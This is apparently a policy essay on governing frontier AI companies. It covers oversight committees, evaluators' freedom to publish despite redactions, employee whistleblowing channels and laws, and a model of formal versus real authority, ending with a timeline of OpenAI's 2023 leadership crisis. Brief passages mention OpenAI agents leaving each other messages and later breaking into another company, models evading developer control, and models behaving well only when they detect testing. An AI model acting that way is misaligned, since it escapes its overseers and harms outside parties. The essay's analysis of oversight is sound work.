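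A committee of five cannot cover every subject. An expert on deceptive models may know little about viruses, so even a specialist body needs to commission outside work. Schuett and colleagues list law firms, audit firms and academic partners as options, but doubt that this is always worth the cost, because a company willing to accept an audit could commission one itself, and the board's audit would only duplicate it. That objection is weaker when the company decides what its auditor may look at, because a committee that commissioned its own audit could ask about things management had left out.

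Generalists who can commission experts are probably enough for a body like the LTBT, which has time to take advice before it replaces a director. The SSC needs some specialists of its own because it may have only days before a release, too little time to find and brief an outsider. Having only one specialist would be risky, since the other members might defer to that person. Christiano's appointment gave the SSC a second, so the generalists can at least hear when the two disagree. If the SSC still has no staff, the two specialists will have to do much of the technical checking in their spare time.

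## The right to publish and to dissent in public

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now includes two AI researchers. If both objected to a model release that the other members had cleared, the release would presumably go ahead, and OpenAI has published no rule that would let outsiders learn of the objection. Overseers who lose a vote, or who never had one, can still influence a company by speaking publicly, but how much depends on who can edit, delay or forbid what they say.

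### Reports, votes, statements and resignations

Scheduled reports are hard to suppress quietly, because readers notice when one fails to appear. But the company often writes them. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, is the company's assessment of its progress and ends with about two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). It is unverified whether Anthropic can edit the trustees' text.

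Published votes and minority opinions show how divided a body was. A company announcing a committee's decision has little reason to disclose a split vote. Meta's Oversight Board can include dissenting views in its decisions without naming the members who hold them. Evaluators can also disclose disagreement. According to Brinsa, METR gave the judgement of most of the staff involved in its November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so readers can tell that the team was not unanimous.

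Individual members can speak without waiting for their colleagues to agree, as Michael McConnell did within days of Meta's new hate-speech rules. But confidentiality often stops them. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, revealed the committee's requests for delay only when he had to answer under oath.

A company can't stop a member of its oversight body from resigning, but it can use a contract to prevent them from explaining why. Resigning also ends any vote and access to information the member had, so they can carry out a threat to resign only once.

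American securities rules help directors of listed companies make some disagreements public. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it in a public filing within four business days. The company must attach any letter the director wrote about the resignation, and the director can dispute the company's description. The rule has covered Anthropic's directors since the company's shares began trading in November 2026. It doesn't cover the LTBT's trustees, who are not directors, or anyone at OpenAI, which is not listed.

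### DeepMind Health's reviewers

In 2016 DeepMind Health, which built software for British hospitals, gave an outside review panel unusual freedom to publish. The panel's nine unpaid members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). They had £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. They used the money to commission a legal opinion on the company's use of patient data and a security review, which found minor vulnerabilities. In their second report, they questioned the company's business model, its ties to its parent Alphabet and its potential to become a monopoly (Lovett, *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). DeepMind replied publicly (King, 2018, *DeepMind Health Response to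 Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*). By then the terms had tightened a little. The panel had agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything it published besides the annual report, and DeepMind had the final say on new members (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). That November DeepMind transferred the unit to Google, which ended the panel, Research Professional News reported.

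The freedom to publish did not keep the panel going. The reorganization removed the unit the panel reviewed, so DeepMind never had to censor a report or dismiss a critic.

### What evaluators may publish now

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time.

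Anthropic announced its terms with METR two days after the Reuters story. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes notes that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's newer evaluators have less freedom because the company approves their reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

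OpenAI's four embedded assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. They can refuse to delay, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to agree.

Anthropic is supposed to redact narrowly, but it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November work. It did not redact the main conclusions about risk. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. It is unclear whether the terms announced in October applied. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

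That reason is plausible. METR was studying how fast AI speeds up AI research, and evidence about that may well help a competitor speed up its own. But a person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For the risk METR was studying, the overlap may be nearly complete, so even a company acting in good faith could remove most of the evidence.

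### How readers can tell that something is missing

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic removed. Its study includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they removed. These disclosures let readers know how much of the reasoning they are taking on trust, although they still can't check it.

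METR gave readers less information when it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. The evaluation mentioned that OpenAI had reviewed it, but Lucas Sato of METR listed the cuts only later, in a comment on the forum LessWrong. They included details of an "assurance checklist" and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". That seems right, but it means readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

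Someone who has read the full version of a report can also assess its redactions. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, assessing the scope of the company's redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons. OpenAI's SSC could do the same for Transluce's work, since it will receive the unredacted findings. If the committee confirmed publicly that OpenAI's redactions had not changed the conclusions, readers would learn a lot without seeing any confidential information.

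Readers may not notice when a public report leaves out a whole company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers in early 2026. METR also wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. The companies received a week's notice of the public report but had no right to approve it. They also had a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company withdraw without METR announcing it. METR may have needed to offer this option to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. But if a company had withdrawn after reading a worrying private report, the public would have seen a report on the other three with no mention of the fourth.

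| Arrangement | Can the company stop a report? | What can it remove? | Notice or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | No | Nothing | From 2018, five working days' notice, except for the annual report |
| METR's four-company report | No, but it could withdraw | Non-public information about itself | A week's notice |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Certain sensitive findings; in the November work, any non-public information | Unverified |
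| Anthropic's newer evaluators | Yes, by withholding approval | Unverified | Unverified |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | Confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay |

### Before or after a release

METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release, and published its evaluation on release day, 7 August. Customers can still use a report published on the day of release, but it comes too late for anyone outside OpenAI to argue for a delay.

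Other reports have come much later. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the GPT-4o evaluation to 7 August 2024, almost three months after OpenAI released the model. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 5 November, and the review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier.

A company can shorten the time evaluators have for careful work by finishing the model late or by being slow to settle redactions. None of the companies appears to have promised to delay a release until an evaluator has published. METR avoids the problem in its four-company report by assessing companies instead of individual models, and it aims to repeat the assessment periodically. That suits internal deployment, which may have no launch date, but a periodic report can easily fail to come out in the week before a particular release.

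### How companies restrain dissent

Directors generally have to keep board discussions confidential as part of their duty of loyalty. A director who thinks a model is dangerous might argue that a public warning serves the company's stated purpose, particularly at OpenAI, where SSC members may consider only the mission on safety issues. But that rule covers what members may consider when they vote. It does not obviously let them publish what they learned in the meeting, and few directors would want to be the first to test the argument in court.

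Directors may also stay silent to protect a source. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Keach Hagey in The Wall Street Journal, the directors felt unable to reveal that Mira Murati, then a senior executive, had given them some of their most detailed evidence. Most of the employees who threatened to leave therefore had to take sides without seeing that evidence.

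A dispute over public criticism had come first. In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, a policy paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. In one passage, *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred. The New York Times reported that Altman told colleagues he had reprimanded Toner because the paper could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. She later accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board. In one such episode, according to Hagey, Altman told Ilya Sutskever that another director, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to go, although McCauley had not said so. Altman has disputed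 Toner's account of events in general.

Altman had some reason to complain about the paper, since readers may assume that a director's criticism rests on inside knowledge, and a regulator could quote it. But the passage was a small part of a long paper and discussed a launch that was already public. If such mild criticism can put a director's seat in doubt, directors with more serious criticisms will expect worse consequences for publishing them.

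A non-disparagement clause can bar people from criticizing a company even after they leave it. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree to such a clause for life, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left without signing and said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

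Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity, which OpenAI had never carried out. Within days the company told former employees that they could keep their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides. In July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained such clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

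Both reversals concerned employees. Panel members, trustees and evaluators have their own agreements, most of them unpublished, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a former member who stays quiet is satisfied or is barred by contract from criticizing the company. Secrecy made OpenAI's clause more damaging, because readers who know that a person may not criticize a company can discount that person's silence. Members could ask for a short public statement of what their contracts forbid them to say.

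### OpenAI's annual report on its mission

The restructuring agreements require OpenAI's PBC to publish an annual report on its progress towards the company's mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so in September 2026 Not For Private Gain expected the first report soon. We have not verified whether the report has since appeared or what it says about the SSC.

The requirement has two weaknesses as a check on the company. The PBC, which is the organization being overseen, writes the report, and a report on progress towards a mission could describe products and charitable benefits at length without mentioning the SSC. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover the committee's work and explain how directors who sit on both boards have handled conflicts between them. It also calls for OpenAI to say whether it still stands by its old promise to stop competing with, and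 start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

The campaign asks for specific numbers on the committee's staff and funding, so that readers can compare years. This is a good request, because a phrase like "dedicated support" could describe twenty people one year and two the next. OpenAI could also publish the number of delays the committee has requested, which Kolter has already disclosed in court. Better still, the SSC could write its own part of the report, as the LTBT's trustees do in Anthropic's.

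### Publicity in place of a veto

Overseers who can publish but not block a decision need someone else to act on what they say. Axon paused its drone project after nine advisers resigned publicly, but it had no finished drone to sell and faced heavy criticism. An AI company with a finished model and impatient customers has much more to lose by waiting.

Publicity is better at correcting what a company says than at changing what it does. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up in its research as roughly twofold rather than less than twofold. METR could make this correction despite the redactions, but the correction didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything differently.

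A right to publish can make companies less candid. In a note on what developers should disclose, summarized by PulseAugur, METR acknowledges that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. Employees may also write less down if they expect to read it in a public report. DeepMind Health provides limited evidence against this concern, since its reviewers had no duty of secrecy and still found the company "very open". But DeepMind had invited them in, and a hospital app involves fewer secrets than an unreleased frontier model.

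Security is a more concrete concern. Anthropic says that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator has to protect such information even if it never publishes it. METR (2026) lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what a non-public model writes, and refers to each model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". These precautions are sensible, but they make it harder for colleagues on other projects to catch a mistake.

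Cotra makes the best argument for publishing the evidence as well as the conclusions. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so it is too early for outsiders simply to certify that a company has met a standard. Researchers first have to argue over the evidence, and they can't do that if only one evaluator and the company have seen it. In a note, METR proposes a compromise in which companies share some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. This would let more experts look for errors without giving the details to competitors.

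Companies therefore have a much weaker case for controlling the publication of conclusions than of evidence. A reader can learn that two of five committee members objected, or that an evaluator thinks the company's monitoring is poor, without learning how to build a better model or attack one. Companies have a legitimate interest in checking such statements for secrets, but not in deciding whether they are published. Even complete freedom to publish would be a poor substitute for a veto over a release planned for next week, or over a model already running inside the company. Freedom to publish would be more useful alongside a veto, because committee members who know that a colleague may publish a dissent have a reason to examine a model more carefully before clearing it.

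## How employees can take safety concerns to the board

Overseers can only object to problems they know about, and they often hear about them from employees. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has started using a new model internally without running tests its safety policy requires. Her manager says the model would have passed anyway. She can drop the matter, or file a report and hope it reaches someone with authority over whoever skipped the tests.

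### Anthropic's channel for noncompliance

The reporting policy Anthropic published in December 2025 covers suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. Other misconduct fell under policies that were not yet public. Anthropic wrote the December policy for employees and directors, but AIWI thinks evaluation organizations may also be able to use the reporting channel. If so, METR's embedded staff could file a report.

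The engineer can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, a compliance company. Her report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out Anthropic's scaling policy. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, held this role when AIWI wrote its assessment. In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to investigate such reports, protect the people who made them from retaliation, and have the officer regularly tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends. It is unverified whether those terms still apply or how soon the engineer would hear back.

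The officer knows the subject and can order the missing tests quickly. But under the 2024 policy, he and the CEO made the final decisions on deployment, so the engineer could be complaining to him about a decision he had helped make. He would also have decided which cases were substantial enough to go to the board.

Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She also sits on the board, so at least one director would hear of them immediately. But if her brother, the CEO, had also approved the deployment, she would be reviewing his decision. A director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a more independent recipient.

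### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). The distinction matters a great deal to the person reporting.

OpenAI employees can report misconduct to a manager, the Compliance team, the legal department or several other recipients, or anonymously through the company's Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The reporter normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation, OpenAI may follow up with the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. It may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.

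OpenAI prefers employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first. If that fails, they can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts to determine whether the right people are making the relevant decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "as appropriate", or conclude that the right people are already handling the decision. The company does not consider this a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee who raised the concern when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

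The engineer's complaint could fall under the procedure for safety concerns or the one for misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. She knows that nobody ran the tests, but not whether someone skipped them on purpose. Finding that out would take the kind of investigation that OpenAI reserves for misconduct.

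It makes sense to treat safety concerns differently from misconduct complaints, because many are disagreements between competent people about an uncertain risk, and an investigator looking for a culprit would make those discussions worse. But whether a test was missed is a question of fact, and it should be answered by a fixed date even if no one meant to break a rule.

The general part of the policy also doesn't specify who handles a safety concern about Compliance or the CEO. It doesn't give employees a way to report directly to the SSC either, so the committee hears about a concern through this process only if someone in management decides to pass it on.

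Before OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns, AIWI reviewed the 2024 version and sent its findings to the company's leaders. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (AIWI, 2026), the group called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. It has campaigned for the other companies to publish their policies. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published theirs is unverified.

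### Sutskever's memo about the chief executive

Ilya Sutskever was a director of OpenAI in 2023, so he had far better access to the board than any engineer did. He still avoided every ordinary channel when he wrote his 52-page memo about Sam Altman.

In his 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that the independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo, had asked him for the memo. He sent it by disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination." He had also written a critical memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

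The memo mainly concerned Altman's honesty and his treatment of other executives. But Sutskever also doubted that Altman should lead the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), as did Mira Murati, who had supplied much of Sutskever's evidence. Fortune (2025) cites an article in The Atlantic reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI. Sutskever said Altman should not have "the finger on the button".

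Sending the complaint straight to the independent directors kept the accused from controlling it, but also left the directors with a long document and nobody to check it. They removed Altman without a formal investigation that could have tested the document's second-hand claims. An outside law firm investigated only afterwards, for a new board.

A complaint about a chief executive needs both a private route to independent directors and an investigator who doesn't report to the chief executive. OpenAI's misconduct procedure has investigators, but they report their findings to "the appropriate manager", and the chief executive has no manager. The board would presumably have to take over, and it would be better to decide how before a complaint is made.

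### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts. They asked AI companies for four things:

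- The company should not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away people's vested equity for such criticism.
- It should set up a verifiably anonymous process for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- It should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets.
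- It should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most progress on the letter's first request, by giving up most of their non-disparagement clauses. They have partly met the second by setting up anonymous channels, but an executive or the Compliance team receives the reports. The letter's signatories wanted concerns to reach directors, a regulator and outside experts, which would make it much harder for any one recipient to suppress them.

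The last request is the most contentious. OpenAI's policy lets employees go to government bodies without telling the company, but it lists "media leaks" as misconduct. A company can reasonably worry that an impatient employee will decide the internal process has failed and publish something useful to an attacker. The signatories partly anticipated this by accepting that employees should start with an internal process once an adequate one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But the company and the employee will often disagree about whether the process is adequate.

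### What California's SB 53 requires

California turned some of these requests into legal duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its stricter rules apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The law gives special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

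- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Covered employees can take such a report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include the press, outside evaluators, or trustees, so an engineer who took her concern to METR or to Anthropic's trust might not have this protection.

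Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising safety concerns. They must send the employee who raised a concern a monthly update on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, but an officer or director accused in a report does not receive the material about that accusation.

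The quarterly sharing of reports with directors is the most useful part of the law for an oversight body, because management can't choose which reports are important enough for directors to see. However, the exception for accused officers applies only to this sharing. The law doesn't prohibit a company from letting the accused officer run the reporting channel and read the report first.

At OpenAI, the quarterly reports presumably must go to the directors of the public benefit corporation, not to the SSC as a committee. Zico Kolter should still see them, since he receives the information those directors regularly get. Paul Christiano sits only on the nonprofit's board, so he may have to rely on colleagues to pass them on.

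The table compares the channels. The Anthropic column relies partly on the 2024 scaling policy.

| | Anthropic, noncompliance reports | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, safety concerns | SB 53's minimum for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Responsible Scaling Officer | Compliance, a manager, HR and others | Compliance | The company chooses |
| What the reporter hears | Unverified | Usually an update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended | Monthly updates |
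| When directors learn of it | In regular reports on substantial cases | If the company notifies the audit committee | If management escalates it | At least quarterly |
| If the recipient is accused | The president receives the report | The company checks for conflicts | No stated rule | Accused officers and directors miss the quarterly sharing |

OpenAI must also meet the legal minimum where it applies, regardless of its own policy. In January 2026 it was the only publicly known large frontier developer, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Other companies may well have crossed both thresholds for that category since.

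### Who falls outside the law

The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but courts may have to decide. A narrow reading would cover only part of a company's safety team. Contractors are not covered, although companies often use them for safety testing. The San Francisco Public Press contrasts this with a panel convened by California's governor, which recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

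Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute. SB 53 makes this more useful, because a large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't comply with its published frontier framework. The engineer could report the skipped tests even if she isn't a covered employee, as long as the framework required them. At OpenAI, skipping a test that only the older Preparedness Framework calls for might not be illegal, because the company wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law.

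Another problem is that the threshold for catastrophic risk is hardest to meet early, when warnings are most useful. In May 2026, an OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving each other messages would have had trouble connecting this to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Two months later, the agents broke into another company.

An employee may use the internal channel in good faith, but the law protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. The Institute points out that if her honest suspicion rests on very little evidence and the company works out who she is, she may have no claim under this section.

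The law helps employees who go to court. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her legal fees. The official penalty is at most $10,000 per violation, so the lawsuit is the greater risk for a large company.

The Attorney General can forward a warning about something dangerous but legal to other authorities, but the Institute finds no clear mandate for him to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

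### Reporting to European and federal authorities

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an online tool that lets insiders report breaches of the AI Act without going through their company. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox while the reporter stays anonymous, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page.

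According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, legal protection for people who use the tool was due to apply only from August 2026, so anyone who used it earlier risked retaliation. European law can also protect people who go public, which California's SB 53 does not. OpenAI acknowledges in its policy that the European protection for going public may apply if the company or a regulator has failed to act in time, or if the public faces an imminent danger.

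The United States has no comparable federal law for AI employees. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which the Senate referred to a committee. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without California's threshold of 50 victims. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. They could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could not sign these rights away in an employment contract.

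Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. It is unverified whether the amendment survived.

A third proposal, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft that month. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) report in *US Federal* that it includes whistleblower protections but would also pre-empt certain state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53's internal reporting channel and protected only reports to the government, directors could hear less from employees than they do now.

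### Disputed dismissals

Employees will judge a reporting channel partly by what happens to people who speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, shared a memo about the company's poor security with some of its directors. By his account, relayed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI later told him that it had fired him rather than warning him because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure.

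There have been more such disputes in 2026. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June a former engineer sued xAI, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). In October three former OpenAI workers said the company had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

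None of these cases proves retaliation. A person can raise a valid concern and also break a confidentiality rule, since documenting a safety problem often means copying or sharing restricted material. Colleagues who can't see the evidence may keep quiet even if the company acted fairly. An oversight body could help by reviewing any proposed dismissal of someone who recently reported a safety concern.

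### What a low number of reports means

It is unverified whether any AI company publishes how many safety reports it receives or what comes of them. From 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. This won't include reports that stayed inside a company, and the anonymization may prevent readers from learning which companies the reports concerned.

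A low number of safety reports is hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each receive one report in a year, but employees noticed two problems at the first company and 20 at the second. Directors at the first company are missing one problem, while directors at the second are missing 19.

In other industries, NAVEX found a median of 1.57 reports per 100 employees among its customers in 2023. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would receive about 79 a year. Most of these reports concern ordinary workplace matters, so the rate is a poor guide to how many safety reports to expect. But a company of that size that received only three reports of any kind in a year would have good reason to ask whether employees knew about its reporting channel or trusted it.

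As a better test, an oversight body could ask who first noticed the problem in each incident the company already knows about, and whether that person reported it. At least two groups of OpenAI staff saw the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in, but the public doesn't know whether anyone used the Integrity Line. If nobody did, the committee should find out why. Staff may have been afraid to use it, or thought it was only for accusing someone of wrongdoing.

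Companies could also publish how long they take to close a report, how many reports they substantiate and how many reach the board. Very small numbers might identify the reporter, particularly on a team of ten, so some details should go only to directors. Anonymous surveys would show how many employees saw something worrying and told no one, which no reporting channel can measure.

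## When formal authority becomes actual control

A warning to directors may not change what the company does, even when they have the legal power to act on it. In November 2023, OpenAI's independent directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman and a 52-page memo about him. They dismissed him, but he returned within five days.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). They argue that real authority depends largely on who has the information.

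### Who decides when the overseer knows little

Their economic model has a principal with the right to decide and an agent who proposes what to do. One of their examples is a board and its management, so we can call the principal the overseer and the agent the executive. At first, neither knows which of several projects are good, but each can work to find out. The overseer succeeds with probability *E* and the executive with probability *e*.

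An informed overseer picks the project she likes best, whatever the executive proposes. If only the executive is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because rejecting it would mean doing nothing or guessing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The executive therefore effectively decides in this share of cases:

(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose *e* is 0.9. If *E* is 0.2, the executive decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the overseer raises *E* to 0.6, his share falls to 36%, even though her legal powers have not changed.

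This calculation holds *e* fixed, but Aghion and Tirole expect *e* to fall as *E* rises. An executive who thinks the overseer will overrule him gains less from studying the options, so he studies them less. In a simple version of the model, his chance of being informed is proportional to her chance of being uninformed. Raising *E* from 0.2 to 0.6 then cuts *e* from 0.9 to 0.45. The executive decides in only 18% of cases, but the share of cases in which neither of them knows enough to act rises from 8% to 22%.

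Whether closer scrutiny benefits the overseer depends on how similar her aims are to the chief executive's. If her favourite project is worth 100 to her and the executive's favourite is worth 100*α* on average, she can expect 20 + 72*α* under light scrutiny and 60 + 18*α* under close scrutiny, ignoring the cost of her own work. Close scrutiny is better for her when *α* is below about 0.74. An overseer who agrees with the chief executive about most things can therefore lose by checking more, but one who thinks commercial pressure has made their aims differ will probably gain.

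The warning that closer checking can discourage initiative applies to open-ended work, such as finding a way to make an AI system safer without making it useless. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with offences such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Skipping a required safety test is more like embezzlement, because both sides know in advance that the test is required.

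A right to overrule can also make executives less forthcoming. In the basic model, an executive with an *e* of 0.9 will help the overseer learn more only if the overseer's favourite project would give him more than 90% of the benefit he would get from his own. He therefore has most reason to keep quiet when they disagree, which is an argument for making some reports to overseers compulsory.

### No release without evidence

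The uninformed overseer accepts every proposal because Aghion and Tirole assume that even the executive's self-serving choice is no worse for her than doing nothing. But an AI release can be much worse than no release. In a footnote, they consider a case in which one possible project would harm the overseer. She can then withhold approval until the executive shows her evidence ruling it out.

If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the executive makes a proposal that the overseer can't judge for herself in 72 of 100 decisions. Suppose five of these proposals would do serious harm, and the executive could prove that 60 of the other 67 are safe. If the overseer accepts proposals she can't judge, all 72 go ahead, including the five harmful ones. If she requires evidence of safety, 60 go ahead, while the five harmful proposals and seven harmless ones wait.

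The executive now has to produce the evidence, as he would under an approval right, but the overseer is no better at investigating than before.

A committee's formal authority becomes actual control only if it receives what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which it can verify. If the committee can't tell whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, a good test result is little more than management's opinion. The committee then has to choose between trusting management and blocking releases that may be safe.

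Time pressure also favours the executive. In an extension of the model, the overseer checks less thoroughly when a product will soon be obsolete, because each day of checking uses up a larger share of its useful life. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. They also suggest that an executive whose aims differ from the overseer's might submit a proposal late to reduce the risk of being overruled, although the overseer could treat the lateness as a warning sign.

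In that extension, the overseer bears the losses from delay, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when making safety decisions.

### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Four of them (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the other two members, from the board.

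| November 2023 | Events |
|---|---|
| 17 | The board dismisses Altman, who gets five to ten minutes' warning, and makes Mira Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigns from the company. |
| 18 | The directors agree in principle to resign and let Altman return, but miss the deadline for a deal. |
| 19 | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as chief executive instead. |
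| 20 | Microsoft announces jobs for Altman and Brockman. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever is among those who sign. |
| 21 | OpenAI agrees to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers join D'Angelo on a new board. |

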